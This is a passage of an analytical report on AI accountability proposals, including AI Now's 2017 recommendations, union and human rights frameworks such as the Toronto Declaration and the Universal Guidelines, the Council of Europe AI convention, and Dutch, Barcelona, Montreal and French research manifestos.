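The medical example in AI Now's post was a model for sorting pneumonia patients that missed a major risk factor for severe complications. The example comes from a 1990s project that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. Researchers trained several models to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. A neural network did best. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it ranked the patient who died as higher risk 86 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for logistic regression, a much simpler method.

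Another model, made of readable rules, had learned from the same data that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. The extra treatment saved many of them, so they appeared low-risk in the records. A hospital that followed the model's rule would have sent home some of the patients who most needed care.

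The researchers could have removed the asthma rule, but they worried that the neural network had picked up similar patterns that nobody could see. They chose logistic regression for use with patients, although it was less accurate. AI Now's description of the network as a system "used to triage" patients is a little misleading, because the researchers caught the problem before anyone relied on it.

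Testing the model on past records would not have revealed the mistake, because asthmatic patients in those records did survive more often. Finding it required people who could read the model's rules and knew how hospitals treat asthma. The case therefore supports the recommendation to give experts from other fields real power. It is also the best reason to want some high-stakes models to be understandable as well as open to review.

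In another of AI Now's examples, teachers in Houston, Texas, sued their school district over job ratings from a secret formula. In May 2017 a federal magistrate judge let their due process claim go to trial because they had no way to check whether their scores were correct, and the district settled that October. AI Now wrote that the teachers had won, and Nextgov reported that a circuit court had found a violation of their rights, but the outcome was less clear-cut. The settlement set no precedent, though the judge's reasoning was close to AI Now's.

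Campolo and colleagues wrongly claimed in the report that doctors overdiagnose diabetes in African Americans with sickle cell anaemia, citing a 2017 study in the medical journal JAMA. That study concerned sickle cell trait, a much milder condition, and found that a standard blood test may underestimate blood sugar in people with the trait, so doctors could miss diabetes. The report's general point about unrepresentative medical data still holds.

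### Why the authors started with the state

The report's main argument is based on due process. Under the US Constitution, a government that takes away someone's liberty or property must follow a fair procedure, which usually includes telling the person why and giving them a chance to object. A defendant can't object to a score if nobody will explain how the vendor calculated it. Campolo and colleagues cited the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler, who had found courts accepting trade secrecy as a reason to withhold such information from defendants.

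People also can't leave a public body whose system they distrust, whereas they could try another bank if they distrusted their own bank's credit model. A defendant can't choose another court and a welfare claimant can't choose another welfare office, so public bodies don't face the usual pressure from customers to fix a bad system. The same argument would apply to private services that people can't realistically avoid, such as a credit score that every lender uses, but AI Now's first recommendation doesn't cover those.

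Focusing on public agencies is also practical because an agency can write a right to test the system into its contract with a vendor, without waiting for a legislature. Public bodies are also subject to records laws, which ProPublica used to get its data from Broward County. However, a small county may have little bargaining power with a large vendor and few staff who could interpret the test results.

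Vendors worried about revealing their code, and ITI asked governments not to demand source code or algorithms. Crawford argued, in remarks that the AI Now Institute reprinted, that a company can disclose how a system performs without disclosing its code. The COMPAS dispute supports her point, since ProPublica analyzed the system using only its scores and later court records, without Northpointe's code. However, performance figures would not have exposed the asthma problem, so disclosing performance alone works better for finding unequal error rates than for finding a misleading pattern.

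### The objection that people are opaque too

Judges are also biased, and nobody can directly inspect how they reach their decisions. If agencies drop a flawed score, they return to human decisions that may be worse. The strongest evidence for this comes from another study by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues, which Campolo and colleagues cited fairly. In a simulation using New York City bail records, an algorithm that ranked defendants by risk could have cut the number in jail before trial by about 42 percent with no increase in crime. Each year of delay in using such a tool might therefore keep many people in jail unnecessarily.

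The Center for Data Innovation (2019), a think tank, argued in comments to the US Federal Trade Commission that opacity is a disadvantage only when a decision requires an explanation, and that the complexity that makes a system opaque also lets it solve problems better than people can. It accepted that black-box algorithms still need oversight.

Campolo and colleagues granted that AI systems at their best can reduce human bias. Crawford replied that people should have "equivalent due-process protections for algorithmic decisions as for human decisions". A judge gives reasons in open court, and a higher court can overturn the decision. This gives the defendant something to challenge, even though it doesn't reveal what the judge was thinking. On this view, an algorithm's decisions should be as open to review as a person's, and a secret score doesn't meet that standard, however accurate it may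 be.

The AI Now 2017 report also drew on the legal scholar Sandra Mayson, who warned that risk scores can lend pretrial detention an "aura of scientific reliability". Even an accurate score doesn't settle which risks justify jailing someone who hasn't been convicted. The New York simulation doesn't address that question, because it takes jailing people for their predicted behaviour as given.

Crawford's reply is a convincing argument for review, and the think tank hardly disagreed with it. It is a weaker argument for an immediate ban, because someone would first have to show that decisions made without the software are better. This is another reason to prefer the milder reading of the first recommendation.

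### From fixing systems to questioning power

For about three years the institute worked mainly on turning that recommendation into procedures. In April 2018 it published a framework for algorithmic impact assessments, which agencies would use to review a system's likely effects before adopting it. In its annual report that December, it asked governments to give existing regulators, such as those for health and education, the power to audit AI in their fields. This went clearly beyond the 2017 report, because regulators could enforce what AI Now had earlier only recommended. The institute also asked vendors to waive trade secrecy for systems they sell to the public sector.

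The AI Now Institute lists a policy toolkit from October 2018, a 2019 report on lawsuits over government algorithms, and a "shadow report" on New York City's task force on automated decisions. A framework for audits that companies run on their own systems followed in January 2020. All of this work rested on the assumption that the right tests and procedures could make a harmful system acceptable, or at least show that it was unacceptable.

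AI Now's emphasis had changed by April 2023, when Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who then led the institute, published a report on the whole technology industry. They called the "concentration of economic and political power" in the industry one of the most difficult challenges of the time, in a passage quoted by InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups. They warned against making audits the main response to harmful AI, partly because audits can entrench the companies that control the systems. They wanted companies to be required to show that their products do no harm. The 2017 report recommended that companies test and monitor their products but did not make release depend on the results.

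The 2017 report already contained some of this argument. Campolo and colleagues wrote that Uber could settle conflicts with its drivers through the design of its app, and that ethical codes rarely mention "power asymmetries". But their recommendations mostly asked companies for better tests, data and hiring. The proposed remedy had changed by 2023, probably partly because of experience with voluntary measures and AI's growing dependence on chips and data centres that only a few companies could afford.

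The institute's 2025 report, *Artificial Power*, went further and treated the spread of AI itself as something the public could refuse. Kak summed up the position at a February 2026 panel that AI Now held with the Aapti Institute, an Indian research organisation, saying that "questions of technology are always questions of power", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Global Perspectives on Openness and Trust in AI* (2026). The head of India's competition authority also spoke, describing how large technology companies can shut rivals out of a market, a subject that AI Now's 2017 recommendations barely covered.

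The newer programme addresses a problem that audits can't solve, since a company may dominate a market with products that pass every test. The older programme is still needed, because breaking up a large vendor wouldn't settle which kind of error a court's risk score should equalise, and small vendors can also sell bad scores.

The panel also showed how much the idea of an open system had changed. Alondra Nelson, a former deputy director of the White House science office, objected that companies now ask people to be content with the release of a model's weights, the numbers set during training. She said the open-source movement had also been about accountability and shifting power to the people who use a technology. Published weights would make many of the tests AI Now wanted in 2017 easier to run, but they would not give a defendant any say in whether a court uses the model.

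## What trade unions and human rights groups asked for

AI Now based its case on the US Constitution, which limits what governments may do. The Constitution gives little help to a call-centre worker dismissed by a private employer because of a software rating, and none to people under other governments. Trade unions sought protection in collective agreements and international labour conventions. Human rights groups turned to treaties that most states had already ratified.

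### What the unions wanted to negotiate

According to the World Economic Forum's *Digital trust*, UNI Global Union serves more than 20 million workers in over 150 countries, in sectors such as finance, retail and logistics. UNI wanted unions to write its ten principles into collective agreements, including global framework agreements, which a multinational company signs with an international union federation. In the longer text, published in Spanish as *Principales 10 principios relativos a la Inteligencia Artificial Ética*, UNI noted that only a few company agreements worldwide gave workers such rights.

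Several of UNI's principles were similar to what almost any group was proposing at the time. UNI said that AI should respect human dignity and protect the environment, that developers should look for bias and keep it from spreading, and that everyone should share in the wealth AI creates. It also called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. UNI's passage on shared wealth closely follows the Asilomar principles, and its sources include an article about them.

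UNI also rejected the idea that a robot could be legally responsible for harm. The European Parliament had raised this idea in February 2017, when it suggested that the most advanced robots might one day count as "electronic persons". UNI insisted that people and companies stay responsible, which would let injured workers sue them.

Other demands were likely to come only from a union. Employers would have to consult workers while a system was in development and again when they introduced it. Workers could demand an explanation when software helped to decide whom to hire, promote or dismiss, and could appeal to a human. They would also have the right to access, manage and control the data that AI systems generate. The right to control data goes well beyond the EU's data protection regulation, which lets employees see their personal data but mostly leaves the employer in charge of it.

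UNI expected AI to eliminate jobs and asked for a "just transition". Companies would have to retrain people whose jobs they cut or move them to other work, and governments would help those who still ended up out of work. ITI supported retraining too, but UNI also asked for social security and equal basic rights for everyone who works, including people in insecure jobs.

UNI proposed building an algorithm called "8798" into AI systems to check that their use respects the core conventions of the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labour standards. A system that failed the check would have to shut down. The number evidently combines Conventions 87 and 98, which protect the rights to form unions and to bargain collectively. UNI didn't explain how the check would work. A scheduling program could perhaps detect that union members were getting the worst shifts, but only if it had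 a list of union members, which few unions would want an employer to keep.

The "ethical black box" was a more practical proposal for a recorder, like the one in an aircraft, that would log a system's decisions and the reasons for them. Investigators could use the log after an accident. UNI also said that open source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for transparency. A worker who wants to know why a program rated them poorly would learn little from thousands of lines of code.

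Finally, UNI wanted global and regional bodies in which unions would sit with developers, employers and lawyers. These bodies would handle complaints and recommend ways to enforce the rules. Although its document is mostly about the workplace, UNI also called for a global convention on ethical AI, which it described as "the most viable guarantee for human survival", according to the summary in the OECD's *Ethical artificial intelligence* (2018).

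### Separate duties for states and companies

On 16 May 2018 Amnesty International and Access Now launched *Protecting the right to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems*, known as the Toronto Declaration. Human Rights Watch and the Wikimedia Foundation endorsed it at the launch, according to Access Now's *The Toronto Declaration* (2018). The declaration focuses on one right, the right to equality and non-discrimination, and on machine learning in particular.

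The human rights groups took their definition of discrimination from international law. It covers any distinction on grounds such as race or sex that has the "purpose or effect" of denying people equal enjoyment of their rights. A company can therefore discriminate without meaning to, for example by using a model that flags a minority's first names as fake because they are rare. The definition doesn't include a way to measure the effect, so ProPublica and Northpointe could both have cited it in their dispute over COMPAS, the criminal risk score.

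The declaration separates the "obligations" of states from the "responsibilities" of companies. States have legal duties under the treaties they ratify, while companies' responsibilities come from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, an international standard that is not itself binding.

Under the declaration, a state must check a system for discrimination before buying it where possible, before using it, and throughout its use. It should tell the public where it uses machine learning and explain in plain terms how the systems reach decisions. These duties still apply when it hires a contractor. It must also protect people from discrimination by companies, including through binding laws.

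The Toronto Declaration says companies should carry out "human rights due diligence": look for discriminatory outcomes, act to prevent them and check whether the action worked, and publish what they found and did. If a system carries a significant risk of human rights abuses, the company should also submit it to an independent audit. This went further than ITI's proposal that companies vouch for their own products and AI Now's that they publish their own tests. The declaration does not specify who decides whether a risk is significant, or who chooses and pays the auditor.

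The Toronto Declaration also gave far more attention to remedies than ITI did. It called for people harmed by a system to be able to complain, appeal and go to court, and noted that this might require new laws. It also called for states to provide reparation, which can include compensation, sanctions against those responsible and guarantees that the harm won't happen again. The duties to disclose matter so much to the rest of the declaration because people may find it hard to seek a remedy if they don't know how a decision about them was made, or whether it was discriminatory.

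### When a system has to stop

In November 2018 Access Now published a longer study by Andersen, *Human Rights in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which argued that AI affects nearly every internationally recognised right. One example was the right to a fair trial, because a score that rates a defendant as likely to reoffend assigns a degree of future guilt, which may conflict with the presumption of innocence. A perfectly calibrated score would raise the same problem, so testing for bias wouldn't solve it.

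Andersen's main proposal for governments was a mandatory human rights impact assessment. Before buying a system, an agency would publish its purpose and invite comments, especially from the people it might affect. Independent experts would then test the system, and the agency would identify ways to reduce the risks and measure whether they worked. Vendors would have to take part, and the agency would repeat the assessment throughout the system's life.

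The assessment would include a "failsafe" to end the purchase or use of a system if it threatened rights too seriously or if nobody could reduce the harm. Andersen thought transparency alone wasn't enough. She noted that Pennsylvania had worked hard to make its automated decision systems transparent, but public comments and open data standards had not kept problematic systems out of use. So she also wanted a procedure for the public to contest whole systems as well as individual decisions.

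Andersen didn't say who would trigger the failsafe. If the agency decides, it may already have spent years and a large budget on the system, and be tempted to find the remaining risk acceptable. Independent experts can report a problem, but they can't stop the system unless someone gives them that power.

The two Access Now texts also define a black-box system differently. The Toronto Declaration, citing the AI Now 2017 report, says states should not use black-box systems in high-risk contexts, and defines them as systems that "cannot be subjected to meaningful standards of accountability and transparency". Andersen told governments to avoid any system that a person "cannot meaningfully understand". Andersen's rule is stricter and, as with the two readings of AI Now's first recommendation, only the stricter version would exclude an accurate network that nobody can explain.

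Andersen expected this stricter rule to have few drawbacks, because researchers were getting better at explaining AI. Researchers at the University of Washington deliberately built a bad program for telling huskies from wolves. It labelled the images correctly, but did so by detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves. In August 2018 DeepMind published a system for diagnosing eye disease that showed doctors which parts of a scan it had used. This kind of explanation would reveal that the husky program relied on snow. It would be less useful if a system used the right part of a scan for the wrong reason, because a doctor would see which part it used but not how it interpreted it.

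### The Universal Guidelines and their prohibitions

The Public Voice coalition released *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) in Brussels on 23 October. More than 150 experts and 40 organisations had endorsed the guidelines, according to *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence to be Released in Brussels* (2018) by EPIC, a US privacy group. EPIC called them "the first human rights framework for AI", which is doubtful because the Toronto Declaration came out five months earlier and the guidelines cite it.

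The guidelines consist of two rights, eight obligations and two prohibitions. People have a right to know the factors and logic behind an AI decision about them, and a right to have a person make the final determination. Institutions must:

- identify themselves publicly as responsible for a system
- avoid unfair bias and unlawful discrimination
- evaluate a system's purpose, benefits and risks before using it
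- make sure that its decisions are accurate, reliable and valid
- record where the data came from and check its quality
- control the physical dangers of systems that operate machines
- protect systems against cyberattacks
- shut a system down if human control is no longer possible

The right to a human decision sometimes requires only that a person assess the outcome if a system fails. In a memorandum explaining the guidelines, The Public Voice accepted this limit for cases such as self-driving cars, where nobody can insert a human decision before the car acts. For a loan or a welfare claim, a person could realistically decide before a refusal takes effect.

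The first prohibition is on secret profiling by any institution. The Public Voice wanted to prevent a system from holding a great deal of information about someone who doesn't know who runs it. The rule makes no exception for the police. Read literally, it would ban a confidential database for tracking suspected traffickers, a ban few governments would accept.

The other prohibition bars national governments from giving citizens or residents a general-purpose score. With such a score, a judgement about someone in one part of life could affect all the others, so unpaid fines might affect their chances of getting housing, credit or a school place. The final version is easier to defend than a September draft published by EPIC, which would have banned any score that a national government keeps on its citizens, even a tax office's fraud score.

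The Public Voice left out private scoring because competition and regulation might restrain it. That is doubtful for a credit score that every lender uses. The EU's AI Act later banned some kinds of social scoring by companies as well as governments.

The wording of the shutdown rule also changed. The draft required an institution to end a system "if it will lose control", so it had to act beforehand. The final rule applies once human control is "no longer possible", when the institution may be unable to shut the system down. The earlier wording was probably better, although it is hard to know in advance that control will fail.

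### Why the human rights groups wanted more than ethics

By 2018 Google, Microsoft and DeepMind had written ethical principles for AI. A company that writes its own principles can decide what "fair" means, who checks its conduct and when to change the text. Andersen argued that human rights are more universal and better defined than ethical principles, and have institutions that can hold someone accountable. For example, if a European city uses a score to cut someone's housing benefit, that person may be able to challenge the decision in a national court. If they lose and the case involves a right in the European Convention on Human Rights, they can apply to the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind the state.

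Andersen wanted human rights to supplement ethics, not replace it. For example, if a company promised to avoid reinforcing social bias, the right to non-discrimination could define that promise more precisely and provide a remedy for breaking it. Access Now later became more impatient. In the title of an April 2019 article, it declared "ethics done" and urged the EU to focus on human rights. It cited the article in a submission to the UN's special rapporteur on racism (Access Now, 2020).

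One objection is that human rights law is too general to guide a developer, since it doesn't settle which measure of fairness to use. The Public Voice admitted there is "no simple answer" to what counts as unfair. A judge would therefore face much the same choice as a company's ethics board, but would have to give public reasons and wouldn't work for the company.

Human rights law is also slow, so it is little help to someone who will be in jail tonight because of a score. It is weakest against companies, and how far it binds governments varies. The United States has ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights, but declared that people can't rely on it directly in American courts, and it hasn't accepted the procedure for individual complaints to the UN. The defendants whom COMPAS scored in Florida would therefore have gained very little from the treaty.

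The groups had a reasonable answer to part of this. General language lets courts apply an old treaty to a new technology without waiting for lawmakers to define AI. States must also prevent abuses by companies, so the treaties can lead to national laws that bind those companies. Impact assessments address delay because they take place before anyone is harmed. Andersen added that publicly shaming violators is often effective, citing New Orleans, which ended its contract for policing software from Palantir, a data company, after press reports and a public outcry. But that example shows the power of publicity more than of law, and publicity can also work against a company that breaks an ethical code.

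A Dutch case is better evidence. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI, a government system for detecting possible welfare fraud, violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court found the system too opaque to check properly. The claimants included human rights groups and FNV, the largest Dutch trade union federation. They won using a treaty from 1950 that doesn't mention computers, but the ruling came six years after the Netherlands authorised SyRI. The case supports the groups' argument where governments obey independent courts. It is much weaker evidence on whether the same law can restrain a private company.

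### Bans, safeguards and bargaining power

The groups disagreed about how much to prohibit in advance. UNI and The Public Voice wanted to ban some practices outright, such as building lethal autonomous weapons or profiling people in secret. Amnesty and Access Now mostly preferred to assess each system and stop those whose risks were too high. An outright ban is easier to enforce because nobody has to weigh the risks, but it only covers dangers that people foresaw when they wrote it. Case-by-case assessment can catch new dangers if the assessor is competent and willing to reject a system.

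The unions and human rights groups also differed on whether to protect people as individuals or as a group. The Public Voice made "the protection of the individual" its basic goal. In a warehouse where software sets the pace of work, the Universal Guidelines would let a worker who gets a warning learn the reason and ask a manager to make the final decision. If the software measured the worker's speed correctly, the manager would probably confirm the warning. But the worker's real complaint may be that the target is too high for everyone, which is a matter for negotiation.

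In later comments on the OECD's AI principles, UNI Global Union asked that workers and their representatives negotiate the goals of a technology "from the very beginning". By contrast, Andersen said little about employers who monitor their staff. She limited her analysis mostly to the UN's human rights treaties, and noted that European ones go much further on workers' rights. The Toronto Declaration falls in between, because it would give affected groups decision-making power over the design and testing of public-sector systems but asks companies only to consult them.

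Collective bargaining also leaves some people out. Collective agreements usually don't cover welfare claimants, defendants, or job applicants rejected by a hiring program, and workers without a union may have nobody to negotiate for them. These people need individual rights, so the two approaches work better together.

### What governments did with the proposals

The unions had some early success at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Its AI recommendation of May 2019 called for a "fair transition" for workers and for social dialogue (talks among employers, unions and governments). The OECD's trade union advisory committee, TUAC, had worked on it with UNI. The recommendation isn't binding, so unions still had to win specific terms from employers. UNI's European branch has since helped build a database of collective agreements that cover AI and algorithmic management, according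 to OECD Global Deal's *Responsible adoption of artificial intelligence through collective bargaining agreements*. Some places have also begun to introduce laws on algorithmic management.

The human rights groups' approach shaped the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The Council, the human rights organisation to which the European Court of Human Rights belongs, opened the treaty for signature on 5 September 2024. Sixteen countries and the EU signed in the first year, as Wahl reported in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, and five of those countries were not members of the Council. The early signatories included the United States and the United Kingdom.

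The convention requires assessments of AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and measures to reduce those risks. Regulators may ban or suspend particular uses, according to Mobile World Live's *Nations sign first legally binding AI treaty*. This is close to Andersen's impact assessment with a failsafe, except that each government decides whether to impose a ban. Governments also have considerable freedom in how they apply the convention to private companies, where human rights law was already weakest. A person who believes a state has broken the convention can't bring a complaint under it to an international court.

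The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU, which isn't a member, ratified on 15 May 2026. Albania signed a month later, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, which at that point gave no date of entry into force for the EU. The convention was therefore still waiting for ratifications in mid-June 2026, nearly two years after it opened for signature, and could not have taken effect before the autumn.

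The UN's Human Rights Council, whose members are governments, also focused on AI at the session that ended in October 2026, according to a Swiss statement that Ziegler (2026) reposted in *The impact of AI on human rights*. UNI has continued to press its demands. Its general secretary, Christy Hoffman, told Eco-Business in *Q&A* that workers must have a say in how employers introduce AI, and called for shorter hours and higher wages as well as new skills.

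## The national manifestos of AI researchers

While trade unions and human rights groups wanted to protect people from AI systems that others had built, academic AI researchers were often more worried that their own countries were building too little AI. They called on governments to fund research, train more specialists and adopt a national strategy. The Dutch manifesto of September 2018 is a useful case because its demands can be compared with seven years of later policy.

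### What the Dutch researchers wanted

Eleven universities and CWI, the national research institute for mathematics and computer science, contributed to the *Dutch Artificial Intelligence Manifesto* by the Special Interest Group on Artificial Intelligence. The board of BNVKI, the Benelux association for AI, initiated the group. BNVKI says the group's main purpose was to help shape the national research agenda, and lists Koen Hindriks and Tibor Bosse as co-chairs. It calls the 2018 text a draft, which the group updated a year later.

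The researchers argued that a technology race had begun. The United States was leading, China was close behind and investing heavily, and Europe was still writing its strategies. The Netherlands had good research and teaching but no national plan, and it risked a brain drain if it didn't invest in its people. They concluded that the country had to spend substantially "if it is to compete at all". The manifesto doesn't specify a sum or how many researchers had already left.

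Its first general priority was teaching. Seven universities offered AI programmes, which received more than 500 applications but typically had resources for 120 students. It is unclear from the wording whether these figures describe the whole country or a typical programme, and some students probably applied more than once, but demand was clearly well above capacity. The group also wanted courses for company employees and a more diverse intake.

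The researchers also proposed a national alliance of universities, companies and government that would write a national agenda and invest in joint projects. Innovation labs had appeared in every sector with little coordination, and the researchers feared that the labs would duplicate one another's work.

The group's remaining priority was infrastructure, which mostly meant access to data such as health records. The group wanted the country to identify its most important datasets and open them to research. It acknowledged that this was hard to reconcile with the EU's data protection regulation, but did not say who should decide when a patient's privacy outweighs the benefit of the research.

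### Explanation and responsibility as research problems

The scientific part of the manifesto is a grid. Along one side are seven established research areas: agents and robotics, computer vision, decision making, information retrieval, knowledge representation and reasoning, machine learning, and natural language processing. Along the other are three challenges that cut across them:

- **Socially aware AI** can interpret people's behaviour and collaborate with them.
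- **Explainable AI** can give reasons for its decisions that people understand.
- **Responsible AI** complies with moral, social and legal values.

Each crossing is a set of research problems. In knowledge representation, for example, researchers write facts and rules in a form that a computer can reason with. People can inspect these rules more easily than a neural network's parameters, so combining the two methods might produce systems that are both powerful and explainable. In machine learning, one problem for responsible AI is that a model often gives no estimate of its own uncertainty, or gives one that is far too optimistic. A medical program with a reliable estimate could pass doubtful cases to a doctor.

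The Dutch Special Interest Group on Artificial Intelligence warned that learning programs could adopt human biases about race and gender, and it thought it extremely important that systems could explain their decisions. But it treated explanation and responsibility as goals for research that the government should fund, whereas AI Now treated accountability as a condition that a system had to meet before a public agency used it. The difference matters most for a court or hospital that already has a system nobody can explain. AI Now recommended that such institutions stop using the system until it was open to outside review, while the group's manifesto has no recommendation for this case.

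For systems that can't explain their decisions, the Dutch manifesto suggests verifying that their behaviour stays within limits that society has chosen. This is close to the milder reading of AI Now's first recommendation, except that nobody would have to do the check. But AI Now's audits needed methods that did not yet exist, which researchers like the Dutch group would have to develop. The two approaches are compatible, but only AI Now's protects people while the research continues.

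### Prudence in Barcelona

Other researchers were willing to set conditions themselves. Luc Steels and Ramon López de Mántaras organised the Barcelona meeting of March 2017 partly because they thought social scientists, lawyers and consultants had dominated the debate on AI ethics. *The Barcelona declaration for the proper development and usage of artificial intelligence* also asks for much more European investment, but its signatories wanted people to be able to challenge an AI system's decision and get an explanation of it. They wrote that accountability should be "a precondition for deployment".

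Their reasons were mainly technical. A machine learning model that does well in testing may do much worse in the real world. Engineers had developed ways to verify older, rule-based systems in the 1980s and 1990s, but had nothing comparable for machine learning. The signatories proposed that, once such methods existed, a European agency or a network of national agencies should validate applications before widespread use. AI Now's 2017 proposals lacked such a regulator.

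In a 2018 commentary, the organisers and their co-authors reported that nobody had yet set up such certification, and they thought exaggeration had become worse. When Facebook researchers trained chatbots to negotiate, the programs drifted into garbled English. Newspapers reported that Facebook had shut them down because they had invented a secret language, a reason the researchers had never given.

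The commentary isn't always careful itself. It blames deep learning for the obscurity of parole decisions, although the COMPAS risk score was obscure mainly because its vendor kept it secret. It is more persuasive on the value of combining people and machines. In a study of breast cancer samples, a pathologist had an error of 3.4 percent and a deep learning system had an error of 7.5 percent, on a measure of how well each ranked cancerous samples above healthy ones. Combining the two reduced the error to about 0.5 percent. That is a good reason to keep the pathologist, though an employer might still prefer to use the system alone because it is cheaper.

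### Public consultation in Montreal

Experts produced the Barcelona declaration at a two-day event, while a university team in Montreal spent a year consulting the public. According to *The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (Dilhac, Abrassart and colleagues, 2018), the team held about 15 deliberative workshops, starting in November 2017, with more than 500 citizens, experts and other interested people. Participants discussed ethical problems using scenarios set in the near future.

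Marc-Antoine Dilhac, a philosopher who led the drafting, gave Canada's parliament three reasons for involving the public, in testimony published by openparliament.ca. He said that everyone should have a say because AI affects everyone, that experts can clarify an ethical dilemma but can't settle it alone in a diverse society, and that people are unlikely to trust AI if they have had no part in the discussion. The process produced ten broad principles, 60 detailed ones and 35 policy recommendations.

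The result covers more of daily life than the Dutch or Barcelona texts. It includes a right to disconnect, protection for patients' relationships with their families and care staff, and limits on the energy and waste of data centres. It is also much firmer on access to code. It says public authorities should always be able to inspect an algorithm's code, whether publicly or privately owned, and everyone should be able to read the code that public authorities use for decisions, unless its misuse would be seriously dangerous. By contrast, ITI had asked governments not to demand source code from companies.

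One principle is less favourable to people whom AI harms. Dilhac and colleagues thought it unreasonable to blame those who developed or used a system if it was reliable and had been used as intended. This doesn't rule out compensation, but the principle doesn't specify who should pay it.

The consultation did not make the Montreal Declaration representative, because most of the events took place in Quebec and academics wrote the text. Dilhac told parliament that industry must stop wanting to write the ethical principles in place of citizens and experts, yet his own team included Joëlle Pineau, a McGill University professor who also directed Facebook's AI laboratory in Montreal.

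### A European network and a French strategy

If every European country competes for AI talent, they will bid against one another for the same researchers. In 2018, *A European Vision for AI*, by Hoos, Irgens and Slusallek, proposed a joint effort instead, the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe (CLAIRE). Existing and new laboratories would form a network, with some acting as regional centres. A central hub would provide computers, robotics laboratories and shared datasets. It would have no permanent scientific staff, so it would not take researchers away from their home universities for good.

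Hoos and colleagues modelled their proposal partly on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. They acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect, because physicists must share a single large facility and AI researchers mostly don't. But they thought a shared name as well known as CERN's would bring European research much more attention. They also wanted European scientists to issue principles on the limits of responsible use, including for human-level AI, as physicists had done for nuclear weapons in the Russell-Einstein manifesto of 1955. The proposal describes the laboratories in some detail but leaves those limits for later.

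Governments also commissioned strategies. In September 2017 the French prime minister gave Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, six months to write one. *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence* (Villani, 2018) made choices that a research community tends to avoid. It recommended that France concentrate on healthcare, the environment, transport and defence, whereas the Dutch manifesto lists challenges for all seven areas in which its contributors worked. It also set targets of tripling the number of people trained in AI within three years and at least doubling the salaries of early-career researchers.

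Villani had to consider parts of government that researchers could ignore. He proposed a public laboratory to anticipate changes in work and test new kinds of training, and an ethics committee to lead public debate. He combined the Dutch and AI Now approaches to black-box systems by proposing that the state fund research on explanation and certify public experts to audit algorithms for courts, independent authorities or the Defender of Rights, the French ombudsman.

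### The argument from national competition

Villani, the CLAIRE researchers and the Dutch group all feared that their countries would fall behind. *Artificial Intelligence Research Agenda for the Netherlands* (van den Bosch, van Dijck and colleagues, 2019) gave the fullest Dutch version of the argument. A system that works well attracts users, the users generate data, and the data improves the system, so an early leader can extend its lead. Talent also attracts talent. A country that falls behind may come to depend on companies and governments that don't share its values. Villani thought this was already happening in France, where the domestic intelligence service used software from the American company Palantir.

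The argument about data is plausible for a search engine, which learns from what its users click. It is weaker for a program that reads medical scans, because hospitals hold most of the data it needs. Even where the argument holds, research grants may not help much, since the leader's advantage comes from its customers.

The manifesto listed Euvision, a Dutch computer vision firm that the American chipmaker Qualcomm had bought, among the successes of Dutch universities. Two months later AINED, a partnership of Dutch employers and research organisations, cited the same firm as an example of promising companies coming under American ownership, according to ict-research.nl's *Roadmap to a national AI strategy published* (2018).

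ALLAI (2019), a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, objected to the idea of a race itself. Its *Recommendations for the Artificial Intelligence Research Agenda for the Netherlands* (Muller, 2019), dated 25 September, advised that the agenda "stay away from the AI-race discourse". The final agenda appeared five weeks later and still called AI "a chess piece in the geopolitical race". ALLAI had a point, because a race rewards speed, and a country that believes it is losing will find it hard to wait for the kind of validation that the Barcelona signatories wanted.

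### Were the researchers asking for money for themselves?

The manifestos largely served the interests of the researchers behind them. The institutions behind the Dutch manifesto would have received much of the research money, and they concluded that every area in which they were strong deserved investment. Hoos and colleagues wanted a substantial part of CLAIRE's funding to depend on researchers' track records, and cited a German scheme that awards up to €1.25 million on the basis of a five-page proposal. This saves paperwork but favours established scientists like those who supported the call. The proposal did include money for junior researchers too. The industry body ITI also asked for public research money, so such requests were not limited to universities.

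The Dutch manifesto came from an interested party, but other evidence supports part of its case. In a survey for AINED, companies named a lack of talent (23 percent) and a lack of suitable data (20 percent) as their biggest obstacles to using AI, ahead of uncertainty about regulation (17 percent). Talent and data match two of the manifesto's three general priorities. Some companies were also willing to fund AI researchers, as DutchNews' *Five Dutch companies club together to fund university AI researchers* (2019) reported.

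The Rathenau Institute's *Research on artificial intelligence in the Netherlands* reports that only 1.3 percent of Dutch scientific publications between 2013 and 2018 concerned AI, compared with 2.2 percent worldwide. But Dutch AI papers received about twice as many citations as the world average for their field. These findings fit the manifesto's claim of high quality better than its talk of a "leading role in the world".

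The best reply to the charge of self-interest is van den Bosch and colleagues' argument that a government can steer AI only if its country helps to develop it. Without its own experts, a ministry can't judge what a vendor tells it, test a system properly or know when to refuse one. This is a convincing case for public expertise, but not for leading the world in seven fields. To check a fraud detection program, a ministry needs competent auditors more than a famous computer vision laboratory. Control also doesn't always depend on technical strength, since a Dutch court stopped the SyRI welfare fraud system by applying a human rights treaty.

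### What became of the Dutch demands

AINED published its roadmap on 6 November 2018. Its members were the employers' federation VNO-NCW, the research council NWO, the applied research organisation TNO and a digital industry team, according to Staatscourant (2019), the official gazette. They proposed a national AI research centre and easier rules for foreign students who wanted to stay after graduating.

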